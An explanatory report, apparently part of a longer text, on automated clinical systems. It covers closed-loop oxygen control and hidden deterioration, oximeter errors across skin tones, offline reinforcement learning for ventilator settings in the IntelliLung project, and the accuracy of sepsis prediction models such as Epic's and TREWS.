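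The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider staff reaction time, access to the controls and training, then verify that users can carry out the tasks the fallback mode requires. How quickly staff arrive also depends on whether they take the alarm seriously. *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control* notes that in newborn intensive care, oxygen saturation alarms are the most common and the ones nurses most often ignore, since many are false or need no action.

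Some devices that adjust newborns' oxygen have no saturation alarm. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* notes that hospitals then need a second monitor, and that the device and the monitor can show different readings even when they use the same oximeter technology. Staff should know in advance which reading to rely on.

Staff whose machine rarely fails also get little practice at taking over. *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* (Lenz, 2022) notes that the draft of the FDA guidance recommended training in which users experience automation failures and practice responding to them.

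### How automatic control can hide deterioration

A controller can also conceal a problem while everything works as intended. The FDA warns that automatic changes in treatment may keep a measurement steady, so that its alarm never sounds and nobody notices the patient getting worse. In this invented example, a patient's lungs fail over five hours:

| Hour | Oxygen delivered | Saturation | Saturation ÷ oxygen fraction |
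|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 94% | 235 |
| 1 | 50% | 94% | 188 |
| 2 | 65% | 94% | 145 |
| 3 | 82% | 94% | 115 |
| 4 | 100% | 94% | 94 |
| 5 | 100% | 86% | 86 |

The saturation alarm doesn't sound for four hours. By then the patient is already on pure oxygen, so staff can't increase the oxygen any further. With manual control, saturation would have fallen much earlier, when staff could still have increased the oxygen. A nurse who had turned it up four times would also know that something was wrong.

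The experimental controller in *SOLVe* did something similar on a smaller scale. It kept one subject's saturation on target by raising oxygen in small steps until, after 42 minutes, oxygen reached a preset limit. It then moved to a second stage, with a higher oxygen limit and more PEEP, and saturation stabilized again. The control was good, but someone watching only the saturation could have missed how much more support the subject needed.

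The obvious remedy is to monitor the treatment as well as the result. Some Hamilton Medical devices can alert staff when a patient's oxygen needs reach a level the staff have chosen. In the example above, an alert set at 60% would sound before the second hour, more than two hours before the oxygen reached its limit. The ratio in the last column would show the trend even sooner. A low threshold produces more unnecessary alerts, so it would make sense to set the threshold for each patient.

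The FDA recommends a warning when a device nears its safe limits or stays at maximum for longer than expected. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation*, a paper on systems that give fluids automatically, argues that the system should also alert a clinician to take over if the patient does not respond as expected. A patient whose blood pressure stays low despite plenty of fluid may be bleeding, which more fluid alone will not fix.

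### Oximeter errors and skin color

A pulse oximeter can give a clear, steady reading that is wrong, partly because skin pigment absorbs some of the light the device measures. In a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings of 92 to 96%, which most doctors would find acceptable, with blood samples. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of these measurements in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients. In a second group, from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The researchers used patients' recorded race and did not measure skin color, so the results show the effect of pigment only indirectly.

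The FDA first warned about oximeter accuracy in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. Its current proposal, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), is a draft marked "Not for implementation". In it, the agency asks manufacturers to test oximeters across the range of skin pigmentation and to state prominently on the label if a device performs comparably across that range. The FDA expects that some existing oximeters already meet the new criteria, and it generally intends to review label-only updates for these within 30 days.

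Manufacturers have been slow to follow the FDA's 2013 advice to test oximeters on people with diverse skin tones. Sleep Review reports on a study that searched for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color in the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of the terms, up from 4.1% before the advice. Some companies may have done the tests without mentioning them.

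Newer sensors may be better. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This kind of figure is the square root of the average squared error, and it can hide a bias that affects only one group. Suppose a sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and average zero for most people, but it reads 2 points too high on average for a group that provides 15% of the test readings. The overall figure is √(0.85 × 1.5² + 0.15 × (2² + 1.5²)), or 1.7 points, but the figure for the affected group is 2.5. Buyers need to see separate results for each group.

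A reading that is too high leads an oxygen controller to give too little. Take a patient whose oximeter reads 4 points too high, with a target of 92 to 96%:

1. The patient's true saturation is 89%, but the oximeter shows 93%.
2. The reading is within the target range, so the controller leaves the oxygen alone.
3. The patient improves to 93%, and the oximeter shows 97%.
4. The controller lowers the oxygen until the reading is back in range.

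The controller therefore holds the patient's true saturation at 88 to 92%. If staff had selected ARDS on INTELLiVENT-ASV, with its default target of 88 to 94%, the true range would be 84 to 90%. Fault detection does not help because the signal looks normal, and the log shows the patient on target throughout.

The same oximeter would also mislead a nurse, but the nurse might leave the patient a larger safety margin. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* reports that staff tend to keep infants near the top of the target range, at about 95%, while automatic devices aim for the middle, at about 92 to 93%. If the oximeter reads 4 points too high, the infant's true saturation would be about 91% under staff control and 88 or 89% under the device. The device in the SAVE-O2 AI trial cut surplus oxygen, but some of that surplus may have protected patients whose oximeters read too high.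 This is speculation, but investigators could test it by comparing oximeter readings with blood samples in both groups.

Hospitals can do the same for individual patients. If a blood sample shows that the oximeter reads 4 points too high, staff can raise the controller's target by 4 points. INTELLiVENT-ASV allows no larger increase for a patient with no special condition, so a larger error would call for manual control. The error may also change over time, so one sample is not enough.

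The FDA's final closed-loop guidance says that a sensor accurate enough for a standalone monitor may not be accurate enough to control treatment. It recommends that controller manufacturers establish how well oximeter readings match true saturation across the patients the device is intended to treat, and design the controller accordingly.

### Faults in ventilator software and connections

The parts of a closed-loop system often come from different companies. Felippe and colleagues found two studies in which mismatched software or connections disrupted communication between the controller and the drug pump, delaying or blocking dose changes. One defense is a regular "heartbeat" signal between the devices. If it stops, the pump can enter a fallback mode and sound an alarm instead of following an old command indefinitely.

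A ventilator's data connection can endanger a patient even if it plays no part in treatment. In the early 2020s, Vyaire Medical recalled some of its bellavista 1000 and 1000e ventilators because of a software fault. If the data port was set to HL7, a common format for sending information to hospital records, the ventilator could sound a technical alarm and stop ventilating the patient. The FDA gave the recall its most serious classification, used for defects that could cause serious injury or death. Ideally, the software that delivers breaths should run separately from the software that sends data, so that a fault in record-keeping cannot stop treatment. A hospital also needs a manual resuscitation bag near every ventilator, because no fallback mode helps if the whole machine stops.

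### When the hospital network goes down

In May 2021, a ransomware attack disrupted computer systems at Scripps Health, a hospital group in San Diego, for about four weeks. Christian Dameff and colleagues measured what happened at two nearby emergency departments that the attackers had not hit, and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023. They compared the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks during it:

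| At the two nearby departments | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Average patients per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

The study could not fully separate the attack's effects from other changes that spring, such as patients returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased. Still, the jump in ambulance arrivals and stroke cases is consistent with a large neighboring hospital being unable to take its usual patients. A hospital's plan for an outage therefore has to include the hospitals around it, which may need extra staff even though their own computers work.

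A ventilator that runs its control software on board can keep working when the network fails, but programs that warn of deterioration or rank patients often can't, because they depend on a steady supply of hospital records. Their failure can also be harder to notice. If the records stop arriving, a warning program may produce no alerts, and a nurse could take that to mean no patient is getting worse. The screen should show when the program last received data for each patient and raise an alarm if the gap grows too long. Staff also need a way to assess patients on paper, and enough practice to switch to it quickly.

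## Ventilator settings learned from patient records

Engineers at Hamilton Medical wrote the rules of INTELLiVENT-ASV by hand. Other researchers want software to learn its own rules from the records of thousands of earlier patients. One way to do this is offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns a treatment policy from past records alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which would mean giving some patients bad settings to see what happens. Learning from records avoids that, but when the policy is finished, nobody has yet seen it used on a patient.

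### How the software learns

The state is the data the software has on a patient at one moment, such as age, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. An action is a choice of ventilator settings. The reward is a score for what happens next, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

The software estimates a value, Q, for each action in each state. This is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. It works through the records step by step and moves each estimate toward

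r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the patient's next state, and "max" takes the highest value among the actions a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 per hour, a reward a day away counts for 79% of its full amount and a reward a week away for 18%.

Taking the highest value causes trouble when records are scarce. If only one patient in a given state ever received a PEEP of 18, and that patient happened to recover, a PEEP of 18 looks like an excellent choice. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepVent, an early system that counters this with conservative Q-learning. The method adds a penalty during training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline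 Reinforcement Learning*, use a more elaborate version, but the basic form is

penalty = log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action),

where the sum covers every possible action. Say the doctor chose a PEEP of 5, which the software values at 2, while it values the rare PEEP of 18 at 5. With only these two options, the penalty is log(e² + e⁵) − 2, or 3.05. If the value of the rare setting drops to 1, the penalty falls to 0.31. Training therefore pushes down the values of settings that doctors seldom chose.

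The penalty depends on how unusual a setting is rather than how dangerous it is. It therefore discourages good settings that few doctors have tried, but not bad ones that many doctors use. Engineers would still need to put fixed limits on the system's output.

### The study behind IntelliLung

IntelliLung is a European Union project to build software that recommends ventilator settings. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (*IntelliLung*, 2025) trained its algorithms on three public databases from European and American hospitals, covering 12,572 adults and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation. They divided each stay into hours and described the patient's state with 26 variables. The software chose six settings: breathing rate, tidal volume, PEEP, oxygen fraction, driving pressure (the pressure the ventilator adds above PEEP to push air in) and whether the machine controls volume or pressure.

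The last of these has two options, while the others are numbers on a scale. In one version of the software, clinicians divided each scale into ranges, such as a PEEP of 4 to 8. That makes 26,880 possible combinations. Only 1,870 of them appear in the records, and the investigators let the software choose only among those. This rules out combinations that no doctor had used, but a combination that one doctor used for one patient with very stiff lungs remains available for every patient.

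Even 1,870 combinations are too many to learn about separately, so this version adds up one value for each setting. This makes learning faster, but a sum can't represent settings that work only in combination, such as small breaths with a fast rate.

Someone also has to choose an exact number within each recommended range. When Yousuf and colleagues chose at random, the resulting settings were far from anything in the records, so they adapted two other algorithms to choose exact numbers directly. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, the revised version they published in 2026, notes that earlier systems handled only two or three settings.

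### What the reward favors

Earlier systems mostly rewarded survival. Yousuf and colleagues argue that death depends too much on the underlying disease to show how well staff set the ventilator. Their hourly reward is

reward = share of measurements in range − 1 + w × ventilator-free days ÷ 28,

where w sets how much the ventilator-free days count. (The maximum can also be 30 days.) The share covers seven measurements. Blood pH, carbon dioxide and three measures of oxygen count double, while heart rate and blood pressure count once, for a total weight of 12. A patient whose pH and heart rate are out of range scores 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.25 for that hour, before the ventilator-free days. Without the subtraction, the software could collect points by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator.

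The ventilator-free days should reward survival for most patients, but the formula has no separate penalty for death, so for patients who need a month of support it can score an early death higher than survival. A patient who survives after 28 days on the ventilator has no ventilator-free days and, with three-quarters of the weighted measurements in range, gets a discounted total of about −25. A patient who dies on the ventilator after one day, with half of the weighted measurements in range, gets about −11. The reward in the 2026 version was chosen by weighing several objectives against each other, which may have changed how these cases score.

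The oxygen ranges are also stricter than ordinary practice. The formula rewards a saturation of 88 to 96% and an arterial oxygen pressure of 55 to 80 millimeters of mercury, while the averages in the training records were 96.7% and 101 millimeters. Because the three oxygen measures carry half the weight, software could outscore the doctors largely by turning the oxygen down. Given the results of the large British oxygen trial, a higher score gained this way may do little for patients.

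### Better scores than the doctors'

Yousuf and colleagues compared three learned policies with what the doctors had done. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates from the records how much reward a policy would earn if someone followed it. They also measured how closely each policy's choices resembled the recorded ones:

| Policy | Estimated value | Similarity to the records |
|---|---|---|
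| Doctors | −8.83 | Not reported |
| HybridIQL (exact numbers) | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| FactoredCQL (ranges) | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| HybridEDAC (exact numbers) | −3.02 | −38.13 |

Higher is better in both columns. All three policies appear to do better than the doctors, but the more a policy departs from the records, the better it seems to do. The similarity scale is logarithmic, so a gap of 28 is enormous. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overestimate the value of policies that stray far from the data, and such an error would produce the pattern in the table.

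Comparing overall frequencies can hide the problem, because a policy could copy the doctors' mix of settings exactly and still give each one to the wrong patient. The learned policies and the doctors chose large and small breaths in similar proportions, but they matched poorly on which patients got them.

### How sicker patients make support look harmful

Doctors give more support to people who are more ill. This is confounding: something that influences the treatment also influences the outcome. In an invented hospital, 200 patients receive either high or low support, and high support helps everyone:

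| Patients | High support: deaths | Low support: deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Moderately ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 41 of 100 (41%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

If the records don't show who was severely ill, the software can use only the bottom row, where high support seems to double the risk of death, so it learns to give everyone low support. An evaluation based on the same records predicts that 40 of the 200 patients (20%) will die under this policy, 21 fewer than the 61 who died under the doctors' care. If the hospital adopted the policy, 60 of the severely ill and 10 of the moderately ill would die, nine more patients than under the doctors' care.

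Investigators can correct for severity when the records describe it well, and 26 variables capture a good deal of it. But doctors also respond to things that never reach the database, such as a patient's color or a conversation with the family. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) warns that software may copy doctors' decisions to withdraw treatment from patients moving to comfort care, because the records omit the reason. The record of ventilator settings may also be incomplete. *Waveform data capture substantial variation in tidal volume and other respiratory parameters* (2026) points out that routine documentation can miss meaningful changes between entries.

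The reward can bring in confounding too. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, calls this "reward-embedded confounding" and traces it to using recorded outcomes as the reward. IntelliLung's reward seems open to the same problem because it credits every hour of a stay with the patient's eventual ventilator-free days. If a patient on gentle settings was always going to recover quickly, the settings still get credit for the recovery.

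*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to estimate how bad the problem could be. Investigators assume a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors affect treatment and outcome, then calculate a range of possible values for the policy. If the whole range is better than the doctors' result, the improvement is more believable. The range still depends on the assumed limit, which investigators can't determine from the records. Yousuf and colleagues report only a single estimate for each policy.

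### Too few records of unusual choices

Even with perfect records of severity, too few patients may have received treatment similar enough to the new policy to evaluate it. Importance sampling, another way to evaluate an untested policy, gives extra weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. If doctors had a one-in-five chance of making the policy's choice each hour, independent of their earlier choices, only about one patient in 9.8 million would match it for ten hours in a row, and IntelliLung's three databases together have fewer than 13,000 patients.

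Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need exact matches because it fills the gaps with a model, but the model may be wrong where there are few records to check it. Using several methods is sensible, though they can share mistaken assumptions. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends treating agreement between them as a diagnostic only. In the invented hospital, every method that left out severity would rate low support as better.

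### Testing policies on simulated patients

A simulation can show what might happen under settings that no doctor chose. Yu and colleagues trained policies on data from 11,585 patients, then tested them on 98 "digital twins". These were computer models of the lungs and circulation, calibrated with data from a hospital in Aachen, Germany. The policy chose the settings, the model calculated how the patient's blood gases would respond, and the policy chose again. The safety limits were an arterial oxygen pressure of at least 60 millimeters of mercury, a carbon dioxide pressure of at most 60, and a peak airway pressure of at most 35 centimeters of water.

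| Policy | Estimated value from records | Met all safety limits in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ, which stays close to recorded actions | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL, the team's own method | 0.87 | 48.0% |

Based on the patient records, DeepVent seemed much better than the doctors, but it did worse in the simulation. This is good evidence that a high score from past records can mislead, at least if the simulator is roughly right.

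The case for T-CQL is weaker. The method uses the patient's recent history and penalizes rare actions more when its estimates are uncertain. Its lead over the doctors amounts to meeting the limits in 47 simulated patients instead of 43, and it still failed to meet them in more than half. Some of the researchers behind T-CQL had also spent years developing the simulator, so a test on a simulator built by others would be more convincing.

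The choice of simulator and measure could matter a great deal. Double DQN, an algorithm without a penalty for rare actions, met the limits in only 22.4% of Yu and colleagues' simulations. But when Chang and Kuo (2026) tested it in a different simulated environment in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, it outperformed doctors' recorded policies at meeting guidelines for removing the breathing tube.

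### The IntelliLung study of 530 patients

IntelliLung's developers are now testing the software on live data. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* by Theilen, Huhle and colleagues (2026) describes a plan to enroll 530 adults who are likely to need a ventilator for more than a day. The software generates recommendations, but staff can't see them, so they don't affect anyone's care. The main outcome is the share of time that the staff's chosen settings fall within the recommended ranges, measured separately for each setting.

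The trial began in May 2025 and should finish at the end of 2027. Three of the five hospitals were recruiting in April 2026, according to a copy of the trial's registry record, Syfrah's *NCT06595602* (2024). The trial was still recruiting in September 2026, with no results published.

The investigators chose FactoredCQL, although Yousuf and colleagues had thought doctors more likely to adopt HybridIQL, which stayed much closer to the records. High agreement would show that the software can produce plausible settings from live data, including the gaps and errors that researchers normally clean up first. Theilen and colleagues say it would not show that the settings are correct or help patients. They have not set a level of agreement that would count as success.

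High agreement with staff may also be easy to get. If the study uses the same ranges as the 2025 paper, a program that always recommended a PEEP of 4 to 8 might match staff much of the time, since the average in the training records was 6.6. Comparing IntelliLung with this fixed rule would show how much the learning adds.

Disagreements could be more informative, because software that always agreed with staff could offer them only speed. The investigators will count "missed opportunities", defined as times when staff give breaths above 8 milliliters per kilogram with a PEEP below 5. If the software had recommended gentler settings at those times, that would be modest evidence in its favor.

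Theilen and colleagues also plan to explore whether patients do better when agreement is high. Confounding would make the result hard to interpret, because patients with uncomplicated illnesses probably have both predictable settings and good outcomes. Agreement could therefore correlate with survival even if the software's advice were useless.

To test whether the advice helps, investigators would have to show it to staff for randomly chosen patients and withhold it for the others. *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol for a randomized trial of another system that gives staff feedback. A trial of IntelliLung would probably need well over 530 patients, since ACTiVE had more than twice that many and could still have missed a small benefit.

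## How software flags sepsis and ranks emergency patients

Other hospital software estimates risk from patient records and shows staff whom to check first, without controlling a ventilator or drug pump. Much of it is designed to detect sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. A program that detected sepsis a few hours before doctors did could save lives if staff acted on its alerts.

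### From a risk score to an alert

Epic Systems sells the electronic records that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates risk by logistic regression. The software gives each item in the record a weight, adds the weights up and converts the total to a probability:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)).

Here is an example with invented weights. Every patient starts at −4, which corresponds to a risk of 1.8%. A fever adds 0.8, a fast pulse adds 1.0 and low blood pressure adds 1.2. A patient with all three has a total of −1 and a risk of 27%. Suppose the software also counts antibiotic orders, as the first version of Epic's model did, and gives them a weight of 1. When the doctor orders antibiotics, the total rises to 0 and the risk to 50%, although the patient is no sicker.

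The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software sends an alert when a patient's score reaches it. Epic's model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for five days gets 480 scores, and one high score is enough to flag the stay. A long stay can therefore produce a false alarm even if almost every score was reasonable. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

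A triage tool turns the score into a place in the queue, usually by dividing the scale into bands that match the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index. Lowering the boundary for level 2 catches more people who are about to collapse, but patients already in level 2 then compete with more people for the next bed. By contrast, lowering the threshold for a sepsis alert takes up more of the nurses' time.

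### The 2021 test of the Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis prediction model before anyone outside the company published a full evaluation of it. University of Michigan researchers published one in 2021, using records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

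They used a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. The model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The positive predictive value is 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Picking 6,971 stays at random would have found about 463 cases. The alerts found more than that, but less than twice as many.

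Most of the 843 patients whom the model caught got antibiotics on time. Only 183 did not, which is one for every 38 flagged stays. Those 183 are 7% of all 2,552 cases, not 7% of the cases that doctors missed, as people often say. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". That is a fair point, since 183 late treatments in under a year at one health system is a lot. Whether the alerts would have helped those patients depends on whether staff were still paying attention after the 37 other flagged stays for each one.

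### Epic's reply, and what counts as sepsis

Epic objected mainly to the threshold. It said a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards should use a higher one, and that each hospital has to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have made a larger share of the alerts correct, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would have missed more. AUROC is calculated across all thresholds, so the choice of threshold can't explain why Michigan's figure was so much lower than Epic's.

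University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a better explanation from the university's researchers, which is that they and Epic were counting different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides "differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis". In one before-and-after comparison that relied on diagnosis codes, the same model detected 86% of cases at a threshold of 5, and 34% of its alerts were correct.

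Dutta and colleagues later measured how much the definition matters. They ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing the scores to staff, and then counted sepsis in three ways:

| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Federal quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
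| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

More than twice as many patients met one definition of sepsis as met another, although the patients and the scores were the same. The definition with the highest AUROC did not have the highest precision, which is the share of alerts that were correct. Precision was higher under Sepsis-3 than under SEP-1 because SEP-1 cases were much rarer.

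Epic's new model follows the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). This brings Epic closer to its critics on this point.

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, and the order goes into the record. Software that uses the record can then predict sepsis from the order itself. The software looks accurate in a retrospective test, but the doctor learns nothing new from the alert.

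This seems to have happened with the first version of Epic's model. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, gives the model's accuracy as 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture.

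In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of Epic's model in two county emergency departments. It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

The model has performed poorly outside Michigan too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 patients or visits, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Very sick patients often have a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests for other reasons, which makes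 sepsis harder to pick out.

Performance can also change within one hospital. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. The model had learned from patients before the pandemic, and COVID-19 triggered alerts because its signs resemble those of sepsis.

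### The second version of Epic's model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. To compare them fairly, they found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

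| Health system | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of its alerts were correct.

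The thresholds in the table show why it is risky to copy settings from another hospital. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more false alarms with Michigan's 14. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because only 1.8% of the MetroHealth visits in the analysis involved sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

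The figures in the table also count an alert as correct if sepsis developed at any later point in the stay, but a nurse is more likely to want to know whether the patient needs attention this shift. Wong and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of individual scores above the threshold came within four hours of sepsis. An alert may therefore be more useful for putting a patient on a watch list than for calling staff to the bedside. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticizes most studies of these models for not reporting both patient-level and prediction-level results.

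To test whether the new version still copies the doctors, Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, as the AUROC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the patients left in that analysis were sicker on average and harder to tell apart. The new model probably detects something before doctors act, though less than its headline AUROC implies.

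If both the software and the doctors missed a case of sepsis, both studies recorded the patient as not having it, because Sepsis-3 requires that doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics. In Wong and colleagues' study the alerts were also live, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made it count as correct. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched models. A bigger gap is that the model can't reliably score patients in their first hour at the hospital without a blood count, so the study had to leave out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

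Dutta and colleagues found that a more sensitive threshold of 9 would have caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases, and 11.4% of the visits it flagged would have been sepsis. Over the five and a half months of their study, it would have flagged about 42,000 visits, or 250 a day across nine hospitals. About 29 of those daily flags would have been correct.

These numbers are a strong reason not to let the software start treatment. If it ordered antibiotics by itself at the thresholds in the table, between three and seven people without sepsis would get them for each person with sepsis who did. The same alert could still be useful as a prompt for a nurse to check the patient again.

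In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organizations still used the first version, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second.

### TREWS, which waits for a stronger sign

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, has done better in practice. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the software was trained on five years of records from three hospitals. It accounts for chronic illnesses that can look like sepsis, and it detects several patterns of sepsis instead of one. At clinicians' request, the version used at one hospital delayed its alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction.

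Waiting reduces false alarms but gives less warning. Across 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 visits. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. Even if every alert they did not evaluate was false, about 34% of all alerts were correct. The system flagged 82% of sepsis cases.

This isn't directly comparable with the 12% and 33% from Michigan. Here, clinicians who had just read the alert decided whether the patient had sepsis, and the alert may have swayed them. The Michigan researchers applied fixed criteria to the records afterwards.

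The evidence on deaths has a similar weakness. The main TREWS study did not randomize patients, although the October 2026 commentary calls it a trial and credits the system with fewer sepsis deaths. The study, published by Roy Adams and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. After adjustment for differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with quick confirmation. The alert may explain the difference, but clinicians may also respond faster on a quiet ward or when the diagnosis is obvious, and patients in those situations could do better for other reasons. The same confounding makes learned ventilator policies hard to judge.

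The commentary attributes much of the difference between TREWS and Epic's model to the nurses and doctors who helped design TREWS, though it notes that the two also differ in training data, definitions and hospital support. That seems plausible, because staff who have asked for fewer and later alerts are more likely to read them.

### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

Most research measures only the software's accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care, and only three measured patient outcomes or treatment. One was the TREWS study, and another was a randomized trial at a single hospital in Thailand. In the Thai trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under ordinary care. At three hours, the difference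 was 5.5 percentage points.

A randomized trial also supports Epic's first model. Researchers at MetroHealth in Cleveland sent the model's alerts to pharmacists as well as emergency clinicians. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients got antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, without an increase in harmful treatment.

There are two possible reasons why a model with such poor accuracy elsewhere could speed up treatment at MetroHealth. The local population may suit this kind of software, since the second version later ranked patients best at that site too. Alerting a pharmacist can also save time, even when the doctor already suspects sepsis, because someone starts preparing the drug. If that is what happened, the benefit came as much from how the hospital organized its response as from the prediction. A hospital that bought the software but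 didn't send the alerts to pharmacists might get little benefit.

### Ranking patients in the emergency department

Nurses make many triage errors, so software can help without being perfect. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) cites a study of more than five million American emergency visits in which staff misjudged about a third of the patients who belonged in the two most urgent levels. Black men were 41% more likely than White women to be rated less urgent than they were.

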